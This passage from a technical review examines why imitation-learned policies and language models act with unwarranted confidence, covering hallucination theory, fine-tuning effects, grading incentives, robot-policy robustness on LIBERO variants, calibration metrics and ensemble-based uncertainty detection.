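Extra assumptions allow some progress. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert knew from noise hidden from the expert too. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using seasonal patterns missing from the data, while fluctuating costs they could not foresee also affect the recorded prices. If the noise adds to the action and dies out after a known number of steps, the learner can use older history to filter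 it out, with no further help from the expert. The resulting policy still infers what the expert knew from a history that includes past actions, so it is unclear whether the method also prevents self-delusion.

### The padlock game

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested self-delusion with a simulated padlock. The padlock has 15 two-way switches, which start in random positions, and a player flips one per turn. It opens when all 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits are the same in every game, but the last five change.

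The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so they flipped each wrong switch once and never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on these games can learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches. When it plays, it guesses the last five switches and then predicts that the lock will open.

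The experimenters measured the delusion by comparing the model's predicted chance that the lock would open with the true chance, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four scores ln 4, or about 1.386.

They then had the model play, labelled its games as successes or failures, and trained it further on them.

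| Model | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Trained further on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | Not reported | 0.05% |

Further training reduced the delusion almost eightfold, but the model opened only slightly more locks. It had mainly learned how often its own guesses fail. That would still be useful in a robot, which could ask for help instead of continuing as if it had succeeded. Training on expert games first also helped, since the model that had seen only random play almost never opened the lock.

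Douglas and colleagues also describe an error about future actions that makes a model too cautious. In a three-round card game, a player who opens with a heart wins half the time, while a player who opens with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds in the next two rounds. If the training games come from players who choose at random, a diamond opening wins a quarter of the time. Only a third of the winning games therefore begin with a diamond, and a model that imitates winners opens with a heart two times out of three. The model would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because it plays the remaining rounds perfectly, but its first move reflects how random players would have continued.

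### Language models that answer without knowing

A language model is also an imitation policy, and its actions are words. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the preceding text did not reveal. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name then becomes part of the model's input. In the training text, a writer who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Douglas and colleagues did not include large language models in their experiments, so this explanation is plausible but untested for those models.

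The first wrong guess needs its own explanation. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. A model that matches the statistics of its training text will still complete "was born on" with a date, because that is what writers do. It may give each date a probability of only about 0.3%, but the sentence it produces is as unhedged as one by a writer who looked the date up, so the reader cannot tell that the action confidence is low.

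Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a minimum error rate for such facts. The share of training examples that contain a fact mentioned only once estimates how often the model will meet a fact it has never seen. If 20% of birthday examples contain a birthday mentioned only once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 version extends the result to questions and to "I don't know" answers. With 100 million training examples, its correction terms lower the minimum from 20% to about 18%.

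The bound applies only to calibrated models. It doesn't rule out a model that never hallucinates because it answers only questions in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know." Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books and articles, so invented references to these works need another explanation.

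*Fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, can make matters worse. Suppose the examples include a question about an obscure village and the correct answer, which a person looked up. A model that never learned about the village cannot connect the question to the answer, but it can still reduce its loss by producing the right kind of answer, such as a plausible place name. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* calls this a "blind guess". The guess is again the best constant prediction, but only for the unfamiliar examples.

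The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data included multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and evenly among A to D for familiar ones. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

The same tendency is why labelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know" teaches a model to abstain. To check whether it matters which examples get the label, the researchers also trained a model on trivia questions with the same number of "I don't know" labels attached at random. This model answered "I don't know" about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones, so the labels have to be on the questions that the model cannot answer.

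Those questions differ between models. *KARL* (2026) points out that researchers therefore have to probe each model to find out which questions should get the label. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) instead uses the model's own token probabilities to choose them. On six models, this worked about as well as using labels of which answers were correct. It fails on facts the model is confidently wrong about, where a warning would be most useful.

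*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies of short answers, long texts and individual claims, all of which found that fine-tuning on facts unknown to a model increases hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes this to the model forgetting old facts as it learns new ones, so it measures the damage as lost accuracy on facts the model knew well before fine-tuning. This is compatible with the blind-guess account, because forgetting explains new mistakes on familiar questions, while blind guessing explains what a model says when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

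### What grading and reinforcement learning add

Imitation explains why a model gives unfounded answers and why they sound like those of people who knew, but it does not fully explain why they persist after developers have tried to train them away. Kalai and colleagues blame grading. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

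They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8, this gives the 4-point penalty that Kang and colleagues used for their image classifiers. Their survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess exists but does not measure how much hallucination the incentive causes.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests this more directly with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points. A random guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. In the other version, abstaining carried no penalty, and the same training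 method led the model to abstain more as questions became less familiar.

Reinforcement learning can also distort a model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The measurements cover only one model, from 2023, but they fit the theory, because predicting text rewards a model for matching its probabilities to frequencies, while rewarding only correct answers does not. However, the padlock experiment suggests that training a model on its own outputs can correct false confidence if the feedback includes the failures.

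In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention. The answer score minus the abstention score was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%.

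Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the preference. A small classifier using the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to answer.

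The paper describes the problem as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That is probably right for part of the 27%, since the classifier could extract information that the model did not use. But the signal ranks only 81% of pairs correctly, and some of the unfounded answers may come from questions that the network represents as answerable. The experiment examined only finished models, so it cannot show whether pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning set the balance between the two groups of components.

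Training a robot policy purely by cloning involves no grading, so the policy is never rewarded for guessing or penalised for stopping. If it carries on confidently after a bad guess, the cause must lie in the demonstrations, the network and the loss, or in the pretrained model it was built on.

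## Tests of whether the overconfidence is systematic

The mechanisms described so far do not all change confidence in the same direction. For example, a network that falls back on its default can become more or less confident, depending on how varied the demonstrations were. Before the overconfidence of imitation policies could be called systematic, tests would have to show that confidence is too high across different architectures, tasks and kinds of novelty. The error would also have to persist with more data and larger models, since otherwise it might only be a defect of early systems.

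Some researchers have tested this by changing the scene or the instruction and observing what the policy does, while others have compared a confidence score with how often the policy succeeds. Most of this work uses VLAs on the simulated robot tasks in LIBERO. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10 (also known as Long). The tasks in LIBERO-10 have several steps.

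### Small changes to familiar tasks

A high score on the standard LIBERO test is little evidence of how a policy will act in unfamiliar situations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy that repeated a memorised motion could still score well.

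Zhou and colleagues therefore built a version with larger changes. They altered the colour, texture or size of the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the background and lighting, or the task itself. The altered tasks used objects and actions from the training data in new combinations. They ran OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ for 50 episodes per task.

The models scored above 90% on the standard test, but their success rates fell to nearly zero under many of the position and task changes. When the researchers gradually moved an object away from its usual place, OpenVLA and π₀ failed beyond about 0.2 simulator distance units, while π₀.₅ still succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π₀.₅ succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two models in none.

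Some of the failures looked confident. Zhou and colleagues asked for a bottle of salad dressing but put alphabet soup in its place, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. They also replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same motion as before, in their words "without any hesitation".

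These examples come from a single task, and the paper doesn't report how often this behavior occurred. The policies also have no output that means "I can't do this", so they had to do something. Their behavior is still informative because the arm made the motion that suited the usual scene, rather than freezing or moving at random. The diffusion policy did much the same when it was shown a cat or a dog.

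Zhou and colleagues also argue that overfitting largely explains the models' better results under changed object appearance and reworded instructions. That is harder to accept, because a robot asked for a bottle should pick it up whatever its colour. Success in these tests is therefore compatible with both memorisation and real understanding.

### When the scene gives the task away

A more innocent explanation for the "xxx" result is that the instruction may be redundant. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how much π₀.₅ needs the instruction by blocking the network's direct connections from the instruction to the actions, and those between the instruction and the image features. Each figure below comes from 200 episodes.

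| Suite | Normal success | Instruction blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 71.5% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 70.5% |
| Object | 99.5% | 46.0% |
| Goal | 96.0% | 10.5% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite have the same objects and layout, so a policy that picked one of them at random would be right 10% of the time. In the other suites, the scene often reveals which task to do, so training on them does little to teach a policy to act differently when the instruction is meaningless.

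The blocking itself can also disturb the network. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the connections between instruction and image, so that the actions could still use the instruction, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero, lower than with both routes blocked. They warn against equating failures under such interventions with failures in naturally unfamiliar scenes.

In another experiment, they painted over the target object in the camera images with the background colour. The object was still on the table, so an arm that went to the right place could pick it up. They tested two more models in this experiment: OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of continuous actions, and X-VLA, a separate model.

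| Model | Object suite, target visible | Object suite, target hidden | LIBERO-10, target visible | LIBERO-10, target hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 95.6% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 70.0% | 0.3% | 54.3% | 5.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.8% | 57.0% | 94.8% | 10.4% |
| X-VLA | 98.6% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 46.4% |

(The normal score of π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10 was lower here than in the blocking experiment.)

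X-VLA hardly needed to see the target in the Object suite. It may have relied on the usual layout, or the patch painted over the object may have revealed its position. π₀.₅ and OpenVLA nearly always failed with the target hidden, so they depend on seeing it and don't simply replay motions regardless of the camera image. Results also varied a lot between tasks. With the target hidden, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in every run of one LIBERO-10 task and almost never in the other nine.

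Success rates don't tell us how the arm behaved when it failed. It may have stopped, wandered, or reached confidently for the wrong place.

Shi and colleagues also changed the object names in seven LIBERO-10 instructions without changing the scene. Success was apparently still judged on the original task, so a high score means that the robot ignored the change. Replacing "tomato sauce" with "ketchup" made little difference (55% before, 60% after). Success fell from 75% to 30% when a frying pan replaced the moka pot, and from 90% to 30% when a mug replaced the book. One other edit had as large an effect. Of the remaining three, two lowered success by 10 points and one raised it by 25. The instruction therefore has some influence, but the robot often still performs the task it learned for that scene.

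### Heavier objects

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tests whether VLAs, like people, lift heavy objects more slowly than light ones. In LIBERO, an object's weight depends only on its size, so a full-looking carton of milk weighs 31.7 grams. Xu increased the carton's weight to 308.9 grams and made other containers heavier too, some by a factor of 25.

The policy received a hint about the extra weight. For closed containers, the hint was in the instruction, as in "the full carton of milk". For mugs and bowls, it was in the camera image, which showed coffee or soup inside. Six VLAs attempted 23 tasks, with 20 episodes per task and condition.

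Xu then compared the ten commands that followed the closing of the gripper, using the ratio

R = (average difference between the two conditions) / (average difference between repeated runs of the same condition)

If R is about 1, the heavier object changed the commands no more than running the same task again would. For vertical movement, R was between 0.99 and 1.05 in five of the six models when the instruction gave the hint. The sixth, SmolVLA, had an R of 1.38 and lifted more slowly. But it also lifted more slowly when the instruction called the container *empty* and the weight had not changed (R = 1.35), so it was reacting to the unusual wording.

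When the hint came through the camera, π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that produces tokens, (R = 1.33) and VLA-JEPA (R = 1.15) changed their commands. Both lifted the heavier objects *faster*. R for the other four stayed between 0.98 and 1.07.

Success fell for every model in the camera condition, from 93% to 74% for π₀-FAST and from 90% to 77% for π₀.₅. In the other condition, most of the drop came from the wording, which called the container empty. OpenVLA fell from 81% to 49% with both the wording and the added weight, and nearly as far with the wording alone. The weight lowered no model's success by more than another 8 points.

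This behavioural test comes closest to showing the same behaviour across architectures, since no model lifted more carefully because an object was heavier. But the training data didn't teach them to, because weight never varied separately from size. Xu's measurement also leaves out any later adjustment. For π₀, π₀.₅ and SmolVLA, the ten commands all belong to a chunk that the policy planned before the arm took the object's weight. An unchanged lift was also often good enough, as in the 77% of runs where π₀.₅ succeeded, so we can't count every unchanged motion as overconfidence.

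### Better scores on LIBERO-Plus

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark. It changes the object layout, camera angle, robot starting pose, instruction, lighting or background, or adds sensor noise. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites published averages of 85.7% for π₀.₅ and 83.9% for VLANeXt, a more recent VLA.

The contrast with LIBERO-PRO arises partly because the average includes mild changes, which raise it. In Higham and colleagues' own runs on the Spatial suite, π₀.₅ succeeded 98.6% of the time under changed lighting but 69.7% with a changed camera angle.

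A high score would also mean less if the model had trained on similar changes. VLANeXt has a related problem, because its developers tried many designs and kept the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus. The altered scenes therefore influenced its design even if it never trained on them. Higham and colleagues tested versions of both models fine-tuned on the four standard suites together, and they describe no training on altered scenes. Averaged over the suites and the seven changes, π₀.₅ succeeded in about 86% of runs and VLANeXt in about 77%. At least for π₀.₅, a high score therefore doesn't seem to require training on the altered scenes, although this doesn't show how the published scores were achieved.

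The figures also differ between papers. Huang and colleagues report 53.5% for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Plus, 32 points below the published average. Different fine-tuned versions or a different mix of tasks could explain the gap, but it is large enough to make any single score unreliable.

The partial success of π₀.₅ on LIBERO-PRO looks better supported. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) reports 500 runs of the model on each of three suites with changed positions. It succeeded in 44% of runs on Spatial, 21% on Object and 33% on Goal, close to the 38% that Zhou and colleagues found for Goal.

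### Visible signs of trouble

Higham and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether runs that still succeed look different under changed conditions. They measured how long each run took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and the *jerk* (how abruptly the hand's acceleration changes). A robot that drops an object and grasps it again would score higher on gripper movement. The table shows how a changed camera angle affected these measures on the Spatial suite, compared with successful runs in the ordinary scene.

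| Model | Success | Duration | Average jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

The two models succeed about equally often, but an attentive onlooker would be more likely to notice a problem with π₀.₅. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 43.4% of runs under the same change, and jerk in those runs rose by 35.3%.

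Across 63 combinations of model, suite and change, larger drops in success tended to come with more gripper movement (rank correlation 0.56) and longer runs (0.52). This is evidence that policies do not always move as smoothly in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

These measurements leave out the failed runs, which matter most here, and this can make a policy look steadier than it is. When the lighting changed on the Goal suite, gripper movement in successful π₀.₅ runs became 28% less variable. Higham and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that runs in which the robot had to recover from a bad grasp now failed, which left only the clean runs in the sample.

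### How to measure calibration

Smooth or jerky motion is only an indirect sign of confidence. A more direct test takes a confidence number from each run and compares it with the outcome. Suppose a robot makes five attempts:

| Attempt | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Failure | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Success | 0.16 |
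| 5 | 0.6 | Failure | 0.36 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups attempts with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The robot succeeded in two of the three attempts at 0.9, a gap of 0.233, and in one of the two at 0.6, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives

ECE = (3/5) × 0.233 + (2/5) × 0.1 = 0.18

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Here it is 1.35/5 = 0.27. Lower is better for both measures.

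A low ECE does not mean that the confidence is useful. If the robot had reported 0.6 every time, its ECE would be zero, because three of the five attempts succeeded, but nobody could have used that number to tell which attempts would succeed. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with π₀.₅ on the standard LIBERO tasks. Reporting the average success rate for every run gave an ECE of 0.017, lower than the 0.062 of their own estimator.

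ECE also ignores direction, so an underconfident robot can score as badly as an overconfident one. To detect overconfidence, we need to subtract the success rate from the average confidence, which in the example gives 0.78 − 0.60 = +0.18.

### Four models on familiar tasks

Zollo and Zemel measured calibration for four VLAs that produce tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They ran each on the four LIBERO suites, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite with 500 trials each. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens the policy chose for its first action, before the robot had moved.

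The ECE ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct on the Object suite to 0.381 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where OpenVLA succeeded in only 53.2% of trials. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often. The other two models did not clearly show this trend.

Some of the calibration error must be underconfidence. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials on the Spatial suite and had an ECE of 0.162. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can contribute at most the failure rate, 0.028, so at least 0.134 of the ECE comes from underconfidence. The same reasoning gives at least 0.17 for NORA on the Object suite, where it succeeded in 96% of trials with an ECE of 0.210.

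For all four models, they also combined the token probabilities with a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. If lowering the confidence this way reduces the ECE, the original numbers were probably too high.

| Model | Average success | ECE, ordinary average | ECE, geometric mean | Likely main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 0.170 | 0.160 | Too confident |
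| MolmoAct | 85% | 0.116 | 0.113 | Too confident |
| NORA | 85% | 0.140 | 0.162 | Not confident enough |
| UniVLA | 96% | 0.123 | 0.144 | Not confident enough |

The differences for OpenVLA and MolmoAct are small, but the four models clearly don't all err in the same direction. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the choice of tokens may matter. A token in OpenVLA or MolmoAct stands for a movement along one dimension, such as up or down, while UniVLA and NORA compress whole movements into codes. A code's probability may be a poorer guide to whether the task will succeed.

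Calibration also changes during a run. In six combinations involving OpenVLA, it improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. UniVLA showed a similar pattern. By the middle, the robot has seen more of how the task is going. The late decline reflects the problem noted earlier, that a policy can stay sure of its next movement after the task has become impossible.

Averaging the confidence over each run up to that point did not eliminate the overconfidence. Failed runs had lower averages than successful ones, but not nearly low enough. Near the end, even the least confident group of runs had high average confidence, though almost none of them succeeded.

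### Correcting the numbers

Zollo and Zemel tried two ways of improving the confidence estimate without changing what the robot does. In one, a language model wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction, and they averaged the policy's confidence over them. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The ECE of the other three models, tested on Spatial, changed very little.

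Rewording an instruction usually changed the first movement OpenVLA proposed, though mostly by a small amount. The movement stayed exactly the same in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite.

The other method builds on *Platt scaling*, which uses labelled successes and failures to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw confidence into a probability of success. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each dimension of the action, because the calibration error of one dimension could be twice that of another. In some cases, this reduced the ECE by almost 20% compared with other methods. However, they fitted the curves to a fifth of the trials on the same tasks, so the curves may not hold in a new scene.

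*CalVLA* trains the policy's own action confidence on task outcomes. The resulting confidence separated failures from successes better than that of several versions without such training, but average task success fell. It is unclear whether the method does better than fitting a simple linear readout to the unchanged policy.

### Confidence in changed scenes

Zollo and Zemel tested fine-tuned models on simulated tasks that mostly resembled the training data. Their results show how reliable the models' confidence scores are in familiar conditions, but provide little evidence about covariate shift.

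Lee and Har provide some evidence on shifted tasks. They sampled five action chunks from π₀.₅ with different random noise, measured how much the chunks differed, and checked whether this spread was larger in failed runs than in successful ones. Their measure, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has more spread than a randomly chosen successful run. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

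| Suite with changed positions | Success | AUROC of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 43.8% | 0.943 |
| Goal | 32.8% | 0.848 |
| Object | 21.0% | 0.484 |

On Spatial and Goal, the sampled actions disagreed more when the robot was failing, so action confidence could help detect failure. It gave no indication of failure on Object, even though about four out of five runs failed. All three cases used the same model and the same kind of change.

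The Object result is consistent with a robot that fails with full confidence, but does not prove it. The AUROC would also be near 0.5 if the spread had risen in every run, including the successful ones. Lee and Har's alarm test does not settle this either. They set a threshold using successful runs in the ordinary scenes, then averaged the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. The result was 0.509, about the same as for a threshold that never triggers or one that always does.

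Huang and colleagues report good calibration on both altered benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.020 and 0.043. Their estimator is separate from the action probabilities and uses the VLA's internal features to score how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations. But they used labelled outcomes from each altered suite to refit the conversion from this score to a probability, and a robot that unexpectedly enters a new scene has no such outcomes. The result shows that the features help predict success after a shift, but not that the original conversion would still give calibrated probabilities.

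Even after refitting, the scores suggested a few extremely confident mistakes. For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-PRO, the Brier score was 0.025 and the average negative log-likelihood was 0.31. If 2.5% of the predictions were completely wrong and the rest were perfect, the wrong ones would have to give the actual outcome a probability of about four in a million to produce that log-likelihood. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern under changes of lighting and meaning, where the robot usually succeeded, and suspect that a few failures with very high confidence caused it.

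### How far the claim holds

The policies in these tests share a tendency to act in situations they were not trained for. It appears in both token-based and flow-based models, and when objects are moved, missing or heavier. But much of it follows from how the policies work, since they have no way to decline to act. Their movements also don't always look confident, since π₀.₅ and OpenVLA-OFT moved less smoothly when the camera angle changed.

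The evidence on confidence numbers does not meet the standard set at the start of this section. Two of the four models that Zollo and Zemel tested seem mostly underconfident on familiar tasks. On altered tasks, the spread of π₀.₅'s actions was an excellent warning in one suite and useless in another. The case is stronger that high action confidence after an irreversible failure is a general problem, because it follows from training a policy only to predict the next action. However, it has been measured directly in only two model families.

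Whether scale reduces overconfidence is also unresolved. π₀.₅ works under larger changes than π₀, but it differs in both architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When Emukpere and colleagues gave two VLAs ten times as many demonstrations, success barely changed and most failures still looked confident. A model that fails less often may also be just as confident when it does fail. A clearer test would compare several sizes of one policy design on the same altered tasks, measuring average confidence minus success rate without first refitting the confidence to those tasks.

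## Detecting unfamiliar states by disagreement between models

Comparing several policies can show how many recordings support their predictions, which a single policy's probabilities don't show. Suppose an engineer trains three networks on the same demonstrations, starting from different random weights. The training loss pushes all three to match the demonstrator's actions more closely on the recorded frames, but they can still differ on other frames. Researchers call such a group an *ensemble* and use how much its predicted actions differ to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

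### Confident models that disagree

Suppose each of K models predicts a steering angle with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². If we pick a model at random and draw an angle from it, the variance of the result splits into two parts, as Lee and Har set out for VLAs:

total variance = (1/K) · Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here μ̄ is the average of the K means. The average of the σₖ² estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to three models in three situations, with angles in degrees.

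| Situation | Mean angles of the three models | Average variance within a model | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Half a metre left of centre | −3, 0, 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Traffic cone ahead | 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 0 |

At the cone, every model gives −10 and +10 degrees equal probability, as the demonstrator did. An alarm based on one model's own spread would therefore go off at the cone but not when the car is off centre, where each model's spread is as narrow as it is in the middle of the lane. Only the variance between models identifies the unfamiliar position. The average command is zero in all three situations, so it can't distinguish them.

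The same thing happens with discrete actions. If three models each give a probability of 0.97 to a different action ("left", "straight" or "right"), the average probability of each action is close to one third.

### Handing control to the expert

DAgger has a practical problem that disagreement can reduce. It lets an unfinished policy act so that the expert can label the states it reaches, and on a real machine some of those states are dangerous. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the learner act only when two conditions hold:

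- The squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action is at most τ.
- The variance between the ensemble's actions is at most χ.

Otherwise the expert acts. With χ = 1, the car in the table would drive itself in the middle of the lane if its average command was close enough to the expert's. The expert would take over when the car was half a metre to the left. The condition on variance, called the doubt rule, is based on the assumption that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous.

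A test on a simulated pendulum compared the two rules, with thresholds set so that each let the learner act in the same number of states. The doubt rule let it act mainly near states that the expert had already labelled. The other rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action happened to match the expert's. On HalfCheetah, with an ensemble of five networks, the doubt rule also produced a better policy for the same loss in the combined performance of learner and expert.

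The doubt rule assumes that familiar states are safe, which is false when a task regularly takes the expert close to danger. For example, a narrow bridge that the expert drives across every day is familiar but still dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. During training, the condition on distance from the expert's action partly compensates for it, but that condition needs the expert's action at every step, so only the doubt rule is available once the policy works alone.

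*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several answers from one trained network, which takes less computation than training several. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use, runs the same input several times with different units off, and measures how much the outputs vary. Each run still takes computing time.

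Menda and colleagues compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout by fitting a wavy curve to eight points. They judged the results against a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the data. They chose the ensemble because its uncertainty looked more like the Gaussian process's, though a visual comparison on one curve is weak evidence. Monte Carlo dropout also faces a more basic obstacle in current robot policies. Lee and Har note that it does not transfer directly to a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) that was trained without dropout.

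### Choosing a plan that no model rates badly

An ensemble can also influence what the car does next. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models to estimate how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan. A plan, y, is a sequence of future positions, which a separate controller turns into steering and braking. Each model qₖ learned from its own random resample of the demonstrations. The score for unfamiliarity is the variance of the log-likelihoods that the models give the same plan in scene x:

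u(y) = Varₖ [ln qₖ(y | x)]

Robust imitative planning chooses a plan in one of two ways. The worst-case version scores each plan by the lowest likelihood that any model assigns it, then picks the plan with the highest score. The averaged version instead scores each plan by its average log-likelihood across the models. In driving, both versions also favour plans that end near the destination.

Filos and colleagues illustrate the worst-case rule with three plans in an unfamiliar scene. Plans 1 and 2 end in disaster, and plan 3 is safe. The last two rows of the table follow from their numbers.

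| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Product of the three | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Variance of the logarithms | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

A car using only model 1 would follow plan 1, and one using only model 2 would follow plan 2. The worst-case rule selects plan 3. The averaged rule gives the same result, because the plan with the highest average logarithm also has the highest product.

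Without model 3, however, plans 1 and 3 tie at 0.3 under the worst-case rule, and the averaged rule chooses plan 1, with a product of 0.18 against 0.09. An ensemble can avoid a bad plan only if enough of its members give it a low score.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar scenes they built in the driving simulator CARLA. All the policies learned from an autopilot's drives in one simulated town. They then had to drive through a busy town and handle three road features absent from training: roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right-angled. Each scene had ten trials, and a trial succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

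| Success rate | Turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Learning by cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| Its teacher, which reads the simulator's state | 3% | 5% | 0% | 65% |
| One likelihood model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, most favourable model | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, averaged | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
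| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

Conditional imitation learning is behaviour cloning with added commands such as "turn left". Learning by Cheating trains a camera-based policy to copy a teacher with access to the simulator's internal data.

The ensemble succeeded on 6% of roundabouts when it judged each plan by its highest score from any model, and on 42% under the worst-case rule, so the improvement comes from how the method combines the models and not merely from having several. Even the best version failed on most roundabouts. The advantage over a single model is clear on hills and roundabouts, but on turns it is within the margin of error, which was 11 to 14 percentage points for each method.

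Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crash scenes for each method and examined its uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They found that the variance between models helped predict crashes but the single model's likelihood did not. They show this comparison in a graph and give no overall accuracy figure.

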